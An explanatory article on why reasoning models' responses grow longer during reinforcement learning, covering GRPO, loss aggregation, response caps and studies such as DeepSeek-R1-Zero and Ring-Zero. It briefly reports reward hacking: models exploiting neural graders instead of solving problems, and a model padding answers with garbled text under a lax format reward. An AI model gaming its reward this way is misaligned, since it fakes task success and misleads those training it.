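# Response length growth in reinforcement learning of reasoning models, and what it shows about problem decomposition

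## How does reinforcement learning train a model to reason, and where does length enter?

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they give an answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and each round of training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. During this training, the working often grows from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the basic reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

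Researchers first took this growth as a sign that models were learning to plan, split problems into parts and check their work. Later analyses traced some of it to how the training loss is calculated, and other studies found that much of the added text does not change the answer. Whether length is good evidence of learned problem decomposition therefore depends partly on how training works, and length enters training at several points.

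### Generation as a series of choices

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or symbols. Response length is the number of tokens a model writes in answer to one problem, including its reasoning. The reasoning text before the final answer is called the chain of thought.

Training starts from a base model, which has only learned to continue text from a large corpus. Given a maths question, a base model may answer it or may continue the text with another question, as in a list of exercises. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 competition problems and used a second model to judge whether each reply answered the question or continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question was placed in an instruction template. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time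 without a template. Applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no prior training on worked reasoning examples, is called zero RL.

Liu and colleagues describe generation as a chain of decisions. At each step the model has the question and everything it has written so far, and it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The sampler draws one, appends it to the text, and the process repeats. One item in the vocabulary is an end-of-sequence token, and generation stops when the model produces it or when the token budget runs out. In the language of reinforcement learning the model is a policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. The probability of a whole response $o$ to a question $q$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as in the standard formulation that *LamPO* (2026) gives:

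$$\pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{|o|} \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

Here $|o|$ is the response length and $o_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$.

Response length is determined token by token, as the model either stops or continues. A model with a constant 1-in-500 chance of stopping at each token would write 500 tokens on average, and one with a 1-in-5,000 chance would write 5,000. Real stopping probabilities vary with the text, from tiny in mid-sentence to high after a stated answer, but lowering them still makes responses longer. If training makes "wait, let me check" a little more likely at the point where the model would otherwise have stopped, responses get longer whether or not the checking helps.

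### Rewards that depend only on the answer

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. For mathematics, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a rule that gives a reward of 1 if the model's answer matches a reference and 0 otherwise. The 26,000 questions in its maths dataset include no proofs, because proofs are hard to check automatically. For code, the program has to pass test cases. DeepSeek also added a format reward for placing the reasoning inside designated tags. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

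None of these rules scores how the model reached its answer. DeepSeek's engineers chose this because they had found that neural networks acting as graders were open to exploitation during large-scale training, with the model learning to get high scores from the grader instead of solving the problem. A rule that checks the final answer is harder to exploit, but it provides very little information, only a single number for a response that may run to thousands of tokens. Liu and colleagues point out that a base model that never samples a correct answer cannot improve this way.

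### The policy gradient

The algorithm has to turn that one number into changes in the model's weights. It does so with the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

$J$ is the expected reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and rollouts. A rollout is one complete response that the model produces during training. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the weights to make the token just written more likely in that context. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the result was than some baseline. The update makes the token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The end-of-sequence token is also in the sum, so training adjusts the decision to stop in the same way as the choice of any other token.

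Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so any change in the weights that raises some of them lowers others, and the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the model's own choices is zero. Multiplying this average by a baseline that does not depend on the choice still gives zero. The baseline reduces noise, which is severe when every reward is 0 or 1.

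### From PPO to GRPO

Sampling long responses is expensive, and it is tempting to make several updates from one batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reported that doing this with the plain policy gradient often changes the policy so much that it wrecks it. Their remedy, PPO, tracks a ratio $r_t$ for every token, namely its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and maximises

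$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(r_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\right)\right].$$

For a token with a positive advantage, the objective rises with the ratio until the ratio reaches $1+\varepsilon$, then stays flat. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising such a token's probability from 0.01 improves the objective only up to 0.012. For a token with a negative advantage, the objective rises as the ratio falls, until the ratio reaches $1-\varepsilon$. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without any restraint.

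PPO computes advantages using a value model, a second network that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. Tokens in the same response can therefore have different advantages, and a good value model could in principle show where a solution went wrong. But the value model is usually about as large as the language model being trained, and *DeepSeek-R1* adds that long chains of thought make reward harder to predict, since the language model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on.

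Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value model. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64; DeepSeek-R1-Zero and *DAPO* used 16. The objective is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\min\left(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right)\right]$$

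$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $r_{i,t}$ is the ratio for its token $t$, and the sums run over the $G$ rollouts and over the tokens of each. The original also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which *DAPO* and Liu and colleagues leave out.

Two divisions in these formulas are absent from the policy gradient above, one by the response length $|o_i|$ and the other by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the division by length to common implementation practice, since the formal derivation does not contain it. Dividing by length also causes the length bias that Liu and colleagues identified. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* uses a single ratio for the whole response and has no $1/|o_i|$,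 so the formula alone does not show how DeepSeek's code weighted individual tokens.

### One group, worked through

Suppose the model tries a question four times and succeeds once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure; their average is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. The advantages follow:

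$$\hat{A}_{\text{right}} = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73 \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

The advantages in a group always add up to zero. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation gets 0.5 instead of 0.433, so the advantages are +1.5 and −0.5.) Rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages as 1 and 0, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any shift or change of scale. A right answer gets a larger advantage when right answers are rarer in its group, and a single right answer among sixteen gets about +3.87. When all the rollouts in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question in that round. *DAPO* discards such groups and samples more questions to fill the batch.

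GRPO then applies each advantage to the whole rollout, so its estimate is constant along the completion (*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, 2026). The successful rollout may contain a false start, the decisive idea and two needless checks, and every token in it gets +1.73. A failed rollout may have set up the right intermediate steps and made an error only in the last subtraction, but all of its tokens get −0.58, including those that set up the steps.

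Learning is still possible because the errors average out. The sampler draws each token at random given the text before it, so under the plain policy gradient, updates to the probability of a token that doesn't affect the answer cancel over very many rollouts, while updates that favour a helpful token accumulate. But a real training run has only a handful of rollouts per question, each with perhaps thousands of tokens, and nothing within a single group shows which steps helped. *DeepSeekMath* also tried process supervision, in which a separate model scores every reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. This distinguishes between parts of a response, but it needs a grader for the steps, which DeepSeek later avoided.

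### Two ways to add up the loss

Training software minimises a loss, which is the objective with its sign reversed. The software has to combine the terms for individual tokens into one number, and *DAPO* introduced the names for the two usual ways of doing this. A sample-level loss averages over the tokens within each response and then over responses, as GRPO does with its $1/|o_i|$ factor. A token-level loss gives every token in the group the same weight, so longer responses weigh more in total. *DAPO* does this by adding up all the token terms and dividing by the number of tokens in the whole group.

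Suppose the four rollouts above have lengths of 500, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, or 4,000 in all.

| Length | Reward | Advantage | Weight of one token, sample-level | Weight of one token, token-level | Weight of whole response, sample-level | Weight of whole response, token-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | +1.73 | 1/2,000 | 1/4,000 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 500 | 0 | −0.58 | 1/2,000 | 1/4,000 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
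| 1,000 | 0 | −0.58 | 1/4,000 | 1/4,000 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2,000 | 0 | −0.58 | 1/8,000 | 1/4,000 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The update multiplies these weights by the advantage. *HISPO* (2026), which compares several such schemes, likewise describes the token-level loss as moving gradient, relative to GRPO, from responses shorter than average to longer ones.

In Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues use a variant of the token-level loss that divides by a fixed constant, such as the token budget, and they also drop the division by the standard deviation. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model by zero RL, using a plain sum over tokens in the first stage and a sample-level loss in the second. Their advantages were still of the GRPO type, so the calculation above remains relevant to recent work.

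### The response cap

Every training run has a response cap, the number of tokens after which the software cuts off a rollout. *DeepSeekMath* set it at 1,024 tokens. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero it was 32,768 until step 8,200 and 65,536 afterwards, and *DAPO* used 20,480. Tang and colleagues began at about 4,000 and doubled the cap every 800 steps until it reached about 64,000.

The designer also has to decide how to reward a truncated rollout. It usually has no final answer, so a rule that checks only the answer marks it wrong, even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. *DAPO* treats this as noise in the reward and tests two remedies. One leaves truncated rollouts out of the loss. The other subtracts a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily up to the cap, so the reward depends directly on length, but only for very long responses.

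### Decomposition, subgoals, verification and reflection

These terms describe what the text of a response does, and a small arithmetic puzzle can illustrate them. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. In one of their examples, the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4, and the target is 32. Suppose a solution must use each number exactly once. A response might run as follows.

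| Text of the response | What it does |
|---|---|
| 25 + 3 + 4 = 32, but this leaves out 30. Try another way. | Reflection: it checks a result, rejects it and changes approach |
| 32 is 8 × 4, so first make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. | Sets a subgoal |
| 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8. | Reaches the subgoal |
| 8 × 4 = 32. | Combines the parts |
| Check: 30 − 25 + 3 is 8, 8 × 4 is 32, and every number appears once. | Verification |

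A subgoal is an intermediate result that the model sets out to obtain, which here is the number 8. Decomposition means splitting a problem into subgoals that the model solves in turn and combines, as the three middle rows together show. Verification is text in which the model checks an earlier result. Reflection includes verification and covers any text in which the model revisits earlier reasoning to check it, correct it or try something else.

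The labelling instructions in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) require that a subgoal be an explicit target proposed before any work on it, and that verification concern a result the model has already computed. A step that only restates an earlier result counts as neither. The instructions have a separate label for reasoning backwards from the goal, which would also partly fit the remark that 32 is 8 × 4, so classifiers can label the same sentence differently. They can also miss behaviour that the model does not put into words. Late in training, one of the models in the study by Gandhi and colleagues stopped commenting on whether its attempts were too high or too low and just tried combinations until one worked.

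Compare two further solutions to the same puzzle. The first works through subgoals:

> The target 32 equals 8 × 4. Keep the 4 and make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. To make 8, first make 5, then add 3. 30 − 25 = 5. 5 + 3 = 8. 8 × 4 = 32. Answer: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

The other repeats its checks:

> Try (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. 30 − 25 + 3 = 8. 8 × 4 = 32. Wait, check: 8 × 4 = 32. Check again: 30 − 25 + 3 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32. Answer: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

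Each solution has 50 items, counting words, numbers and operators but not punctuation. Both are correct, so each gets an outcome reward of 1. If they also have equal token counts and fall in the same group, they have the same advantage and the same weight per token under either loss, and the update reinforces both ways of writing equally. The solution with subgoals states two intermediate targets and uses them to build the answer. The other gives the whole expression in its first line and finishes confirming it by the twentieth item. If that first guess had been wrong, checking it could have led to a correction, but here the next 22 items only repeat the arithmetic. A graph of response length would show both solutions as the same point.

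## What did DeepSeek-R1-Zero and later training runs show?

Response length became a research topic because of two graphs from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which showed accuracy on a hard maths exam rising and responses getting longer during training. To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek's researchers trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model, by zero RL for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, so the model wrote about 5.3 million responses. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that responses lengthened steadily over the run, reaching thousands of tokens.

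The exam was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems with whole-number answers. The model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 problems to about 23. When the researchers took the most common answer among 16 responses to each problem, the trained model's accuracy was 86.7%.

DeepSeek's two graphs show response length on the training questions and accuracy on AIME, so they cannot show whether the longer responses were the ones that turned wrong answers into right ones. A breakdown of accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, gives a little more evidence. Accuracy on levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there, while it rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5. If longer responses improved accuracy late in training, they did so mostly on hard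 problems. The length graph averages over all training questions, so it doesn't show whether the model also wrote more on easy ones, as the trillion-parameter Ring-Zero model later did.

### Reflective words and the "aha moment"

DeepSeek's researchers also counted words that suggest reflection. Three people proposed words and merged them into a list that included "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

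This measure is rough because "but" and "however" also join ordinary statements, and "evaluate" may repeat the wording of the problem. Liu and colleagues left "wait" out of their own list for testing base models because it often flagged text that contained no reflection.

The best-known evidence is a single passage from an intermediate version of the model. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of

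$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x, \qquad a > 1.$$

The model squares both sides, isolates the remaining root and squares again to get $x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$. Some lines later it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returns to the original equation, squares both sides and prepares to square again.

DeepSeek's printed passage ends there, before any answer. It is a clear case of reflection, but the new attempt repeats the two steps of the old one, and those steps were already correct. The passage also contains no subgoal. One way to finish the problem is to treat the equation as a quadratic in $a$ instead of a quartic in $x$. It then factors:

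$$(a - x^2 - x - 1)(a - x^2 + x) = 0$$

With $a > 1$, only $a = x^2 + x + 1$ fits the original equation, so the single solution is $x = \tfrac{1}{2}(\sqrt{4a-3} - 1)$. The model makes no move towards that factorisation in the printed lines, though it may have found it later. The passage became famous for its tone, but its tone is little evidence of whether the model had learned to break the problem up.

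*DeepSeek-R1* says that the increase in thinking time "fosters the autonomous development of sophisticated behaviors", such as reflection and the systematic exploration of alternatives, and that these behaviours raise accuracy. It describes the growth in length as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". On this account, length comes first and better strategies follow. However, the simultaneous rise in length and accuracy is equally compatible with the reverse order, in which the reward favours strategies that happen to take more tokens.

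### The jump at step 8,200

The statement about external modifications conflicts with the training details in the same paper. DeepSeek doubled the response cap at step 8,200, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that both performance and response length jumped at that step "as a result". The jump is one of the most visible features of the paper's graphs.

Part of a jump in length like this requires no learning. A rollout that hit the old cap counted as 32,768 tokens long, however far it would have run. Suppose 10% of rollouts hit the cap and would otherwise have averaged 50,000 tokens. Raising the cap then adds 0.1 × (50,000 − 32,768), or about 1,700 tokens, to the average response before the model's weights change. Learning can add more later, because a long solution that the software used to cut off and mark wrong can now finish and earn a reward, and the next updates make similar responses more likely.

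The jump in accuracy is harder to interpret because the token limit for the AIME tests during training may also have risen after step 8,200. If it did, some problems would have become solvable for that reason alone. DeepSeek limited outputs to 32,768 tokens in its final benchmark tests. If the same limit applied to the AIME tests throughout training, the extra accuracy must have come from changed weights.

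The spikes in "wait" after step 8,000 fall close enough to the cap change to suggest a connection. A model that starts over at token 25,000 is much more likely to finish under the larger cap, so training would penalize late restarts less. But "after step 8,000" is too imprecise to show whether the spikes began before the cap rose at step 8,200. If they did, the larger cap did not start them. The model also used "wait" occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, under the old cap. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy used in GRPO's drift penalty every 400 steps, including at step 8,000, but the 19 earlier replacements were not followed by a comparable spike, so this is an unlikely cause.

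The cap affected response length, and the near-coincidence suggests it may also have affected how often the model reconsidered. It cannot explain the steady growth over the first 8,200 steps, when the cap stayed the same. To measure its effect on the use of "wait", DeepSeek would need a second run from the same checkpoint with the cap left at 32,768.

### Lengths measured from outside

Liu and colleagues ran both DeepSeek-V3-Base and the finished DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 500 MATH questions and grouped the responses by outcome. They measured response length in characters, not tokens, and excluded responses that reached the length limit.

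| Response | Base model | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |
| Answer not in the required format | 881 | 7,870 | 8.9 times |

At a typical three or four characters per token, 4,965 characters is somewhere between 1,200 and 1,700 tokens.

Wrong answers were 1.67 times as long as right ones in the base model and 1.65 times as long in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, so training lengthened right and wrong answers by about the same proportion. Liu and colleagues suggest that harder questions need longer responses and also produce more errors, which would account for the gap in both models.

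The correct and incorrect groups also contain different questions after training, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero correctly answers most of the questions that the base model got wrong. These questions were probably among the easier ones in the incorrect group but harder than most in the correct group, so moving them would raise the average length of both groups even if the model wrote no more on any question. This effect is probably small next to an eightfold increase, since the base model's three averages all lie between 621 and 1,039 characters. But it means the table doesn't show how much responses grew on a fixed set of problems.

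DeepSeek's count of reflective words, such as "but" and "check", rose fivefold to sevenfold. If that rise is per response, and if length on those problems grew about as much as it did on MATH, then reflective words did not become more frequent per line of text. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two measurements used different problems and slightly different starting points. Still, longer text alone would be expected to contain more reflective words, so the rising count is weak evidence of a change in how the model reasons.

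### Early replications

Other groups soon tried the method on smaller models. TinyZero was online by 24 January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released its model, and SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero had appeared by March. According to Liu and colleagues, all three reproduced the growth in response length, using various algorithms and implementations. The growth therefore doesn't depend on DeepSeek's code or on a very large model.

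The replications are only partly independent of one another. Most started from Qwen2.5 models, which already answer questions like a trained assistant. Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO instead of GRPO, but its software, like GRPO, divided the loss by response length, which Liu and colleagues suspect makes responses longer.

Liu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model with output limits of 3,000 and 8,000 tokens. Its average score on five maths benchmarks was 43.0% with the lower limit and 45.9% with the higher one. On AIME 2024, it solved 4 of 30 problems (13.3%) with either limit. A Qwen model of the same size, which DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, averaged 28.5% on the five benchmarks with the lower limit and 54.7% with the higher one. Both models write longer responses than their base models, but only the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions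 depended heavily on having more than 3,000 tokens.

Large gains were also possible with a small token limit. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can handle only about 4,000 tokens in total. With a limit of 3,000 tokens, the trained model averaged 51.4% on the same five benchmarks, up from 38.2% for the base model with its best prompt, and scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. A model trained by zero RL can thus beat a replication that had a larger token budget, although the two also differ in starting model and training data.

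### Ring-Zero

Ring-Zero, from Ant Group and Renmin University of China, is a much larger test. Tang and colleagues trained two base models, one with a trillion parameters and the other with 104 billion. The larger model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025 after 3,600 steps of the first training stage. The smaller one scored 71.7% and 63.5% after 5,200 steps.

The training curves look like DeepSeek's. Reward and response length rose together for the first 2,800 steps, and both kept rising after Tang and colleagues switched to harder problems. But the length cap was also rising, and had doubled three times by step 2,800. Tang and colleagues also chose a token-level loss in this stage to encourage longer responses. Length growth in this run was partly a design goal, so it is weaker evidence of what the model discovered unprompted.

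They ran the kind of comparison that DeepSeek-R1-Zero lacks, training the 104-billion-parameter model with a cap of 16,000 tokens and with a cap of 32,000. Average responses were nearly twice as long under the larger cap, but the reward was only marginally higher. They interpret this as the model using the available tokens whether or not a problem needs them. The result makes it more plausible that doubling the cap at step 8,200 accounts for much of the jump in length in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It does not settle what caused the jump in accuracy there, since a different model on different problems may have benefited more from the extra tokens.

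In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, responses grew longer without any added reasoning. The reward included a point for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format, and one version of this rule did not require the response to end after the answer. Responses quickly became longer while the reward stayed flat. When the researchers read the responses, they found that the model was adding endless garbled text after its answer. A stricter rule that gave credit only to responses that ended properly stopped this. A graph of average length would not distinguish such text from extra problem-solving, though a flat reward curve is a warning sign.

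Tang and colleagues also measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts at a problem was correct, a rough test of which problems the model can solve at all. This figure rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on single attempts continued to climb. They conclude that training first uncovers new ways to solve problems and then makes the model use them more reliably. If so, much of the later growth in length came after the range of solvable problems had stopped expanding. Longer responses could still have helped in that period, for instance by letting the model catch mistakes.

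### Runs in which length stayed flat or fell

If longer responses were necessary for learning to reason from outcome rewards, accuracy should not rise without them. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter base model, in eight ways. Some runs used a program or a model to check answers, and others used a reward model, which scores a whole response by predicted human preferences. All used PPO with a cap of 3,072 tokens. The base model's median response on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, was 466 tokens long. After training, the median for every run was between 433 and 557 tokens.

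Accuracy still rose. In the run that trained on maths problems with a rule-based checker, it went from 71.6% to 79.8% on MATH500 and from 7.7% to 14.3% on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. Yin and colleagues sorted the MATH500 errors made before and after training. The share of responses with correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer fell from 1.8% to 0.6%, while the share with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from fewer reasoning errors, though some of it may not reflect better mathematics, because that category also included responses that had broken down into repetition.

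Their results also show that whether responses grew or shrank can depend on the statistic used. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 open-ended requests, a quarter of the base model's responses ran into a 4,096-token limit. After training with the maths checker, only 3.2% did. The average response shortened from 1,444 tokens to 861 because far fewer responses reached the limit, but the median lengthened from 613 to 734. DeepSeek's graph plots averages, which a small number of very long responses can move.

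*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports that median response length fell in two models, Qwen3 8B and GLM-Z1-9B, during training. The researchers trained them on 374 short Python exercises from the MBPP benchmark, with a cap of 4,096 tokens. The reward was the share of unit tests that a program passed, with a small penalty for responses that contained no code block. On held-out exercises, Qwen3 8B's average score rose from 0.487 to 0.884 and GLM-Z1-9B's from 0.609 to 0.884. The median length also fell when the researchers reversed all the test results in a randomly chosen 10% of groups.

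Early responses in these runs were long and sometimes repetitive, with paragraphs that opened with "Alternatively" or "But wait", and they often used up the token budget before giving an answer. Reflective words were already plentiful at the start, when scores were low, whereas in DeepSeek-R1-Zero they became more common as accuracy rose. Training then improved the scores and shortened the responses. Plesner and colleagues point out that shorter responses may simply have helped the models finish within the token budget. They cannot tell whether the models became better at programming or just better at finishing their answers, so these runs do not establish that brevity improves reasoning.

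A designer can also set the length through the reward. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts sound, on about 40,000 questions about audio clips. Besides correctness and format, a judge model scored each response against criteria written for that question. Longer reasoning satisfies more criteria, so this part of the reward encourages length. To balance it, they added the term

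$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{|o|}{L}$$

where $|o|$ is the length of the reasoning and $L$ is a fixed reference length. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the 1 drops out and the term works as a straight charge per token. Yu and colleagues report that reasoning length settled at a stable level, avoiding "both degenerate collapse and unbounded growth". They wanted this balance because some audio questions depend mainly on hearing a sound correctly, and extra reasoning about them adds cost and a risk of invented detail. The length at which such a run settles depends on the weights of the reward terms as well as on the difficulty of the questions.

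### Starting model, task and cap

The main runs without a price on length compare as follows.

| Run | Starting model | Task | Response cap (tokens) | Length during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion parameters | Maths, code, logic | 32,768, then 65,536 | Rose into the thousands of tokens | AIME 2024: 15.6% to 77.9% |
| Tang and colleagues, first stage | Ling-2.5 base model, 1 trillion | Maths | About 4,000, raised in stages to 64,000 | Rose throughout | AIME 2024: 89.1% at the end |
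| Yin and colleagues, maths checker | Qwen3-4B-Base, 4 billion | Competition maths | 3,072 | Median stayed close to 466 tokens | MATH500: 71.6% to 79.8% |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B and GLM-Z1-9B | Short Python programs | 4,096 | Median fell | Test score: 0.487 and 0.609, both to 0.884 |

Models that give short answers before training do not always give much longer ones afterwards. DeepSeek-V3-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base both started with short answers to maths problems, but only the DeepSeek model's answers became much longer. A tight cap on response length does not fully explain the difference either. Yin and colleagues' cap was more than six times their base model's median response length on MATH500, so a typical response had plenty of room to grow. In the Python runs, by contrast, many early responses hit the cap, and the reward favoured those that finished.

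Task difficulty probably matters. A short Python exercise rarely needs thousands of tokens, whereas an AIME problem may need several attempts. The amount of training differs even more. Yin and colleagues' model generated about 61,000 responses during training and each of Plesner and colleagues' models about 200,000, compared with 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Length might have started to climb in the smaller runs if they had continued. But those runs had already produced sizeable gains in accuracy when they stopped, so at least the early gains from outcome rewards do not require longer responses.

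## Does the added text contain more planning and subgoals?

Where training does make responses longer, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the growth is evidence of learned decomposition only if the new text contains more of it. One way to check is to divide the length $L$ of a response into the tokens the model spends on subgoals, on checks, on attempts that it abandons or repeats, and on everything else:

$$L = n_{\text{sub}}\,t_{\text{sub}} + n_{\text{check}}\,t_{\text{check}} + L_{\text{restart}} + L_{\text{other}}$$

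Here $n_{\text{sub}}$ is the number of subgoals and $t_{\text{sub}}$ is the average number of tokens per subgoal. The checks have a number and an average length in the same way. $L_{\text{other}}$ covers such things as restating the problem and giving the final answer. Suppose training lengthens a typical response from 600 tokens to 2,400. Growth in any one quantity could account for it:

| What grew | Subgoals | Tokens per subgoal | Checks (60 tokens each) | Restarts (tokens) | Other (tokens) | Total |
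|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 120 | 1 | 0 | 60 | 600 |
| Number of subgoals | 19 | 120 | 1 | 0 | 60 | 2,400 |
| Work on each subgoal | 4 | 570 | 1 | 0 | 60 | 2,400 |
| Number of checks | 4 | 120 | 31 | 0 | 60 | 2,400 |
| Restarts | 4 | 120 | 1 | 1,800 | 60 | 2,400 |

Only the response with 19 subgoals is direct evidence that the model splits problems more finely than before.

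Real responses are harder to divide because an abandoned attempt usually has its own subgoals, and a model that starts over may set the same ones again. A raw count would rise with every restart, so the first term should include only distinct subgoals that lead to the final answer. A higher count also doesn't necessarily mean better planning. In the "aha moment" problem, one well-chosen subgoal, factoring the equation as a quadratic in $a$, avoids the need to solve a quartic. A model could therefore get better at decomposition while its responses become shorter.

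### Length with and without the behaviours

Gandhi and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the length of a response from its content. They trained two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. They used PPO for 250 steps and capped responses at 1,024 tokens. Both models started with low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy began to climb. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

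The researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, count four behaviours in each response: verification, subgoal setting, backtracking (dropping an approach after finding an error) and backward chaining (reasoning from the target back to the given numbers). Qwen's improvement coincided mainly with a rise in verification and backtracking. Llama showed little of any of the four throughout. Even before training, Qwen had higher rates of all four than both Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twenty times Qwen's size.

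Response length and the four behaviours rose together in Qwen, so we cannot tell from its training curves which mattered. Gandhi and colleagues therefore "primed" the models before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning them on 1,000 worked puzzles that they had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write. One set showed all four behaviours, one showed only backtracking, and three paired backtracking with one other behaviour. After this priming, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had.

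Two further sets served as controls. One had an empty chain of thought, and the other had chains of placeholder tokens as long as those in the set with all four behaviours. A model runs its whole network once for every token it writes, so a longer response gives it more computation before it answers, whatever the tokens are. Long examples also teach it to postpone the answer. The placeholder examples provide both without any reasoning. Llama reached only 30–35% with either control, about the same as with no priming, so length alone was not enough to produce the improvement seen with the four behaviours.

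A third set was used to test whether Llama had simply benefited from seeing correct solutions. It contained all four behaviours, but every answer in it was wrong. Llama did just as well after training on this set as after training on the correct one.

The placeholder chains, however, lack arithmetic as well as the four behaviours, so this control rules out length alone as the cause but not ordinary calculation. Another experiment comes closer to isolating the behaviours. The researchers used a larger Qwen model to sort mathematical web pages by whether they showed the behaviours, and to rewrite both groups in the same question, thought and answer format. Each group contained 8.3 million tokens. Llama matched Qwen after further pretraining on the pages with the behaviours, but improved little after further pretraining on the others. Both groups contain real mathematics, so the behaviours are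 the most likely cause, although pages that show them may also explain things better in other ways.

In these experiments, reinforcement learning after priming with all four behaviours made backtracking and verification more common, but made subgoal setting and backward chaining rarer. Subgoal setting persisted, however, when the priming examples had paired it with backtracking alone.

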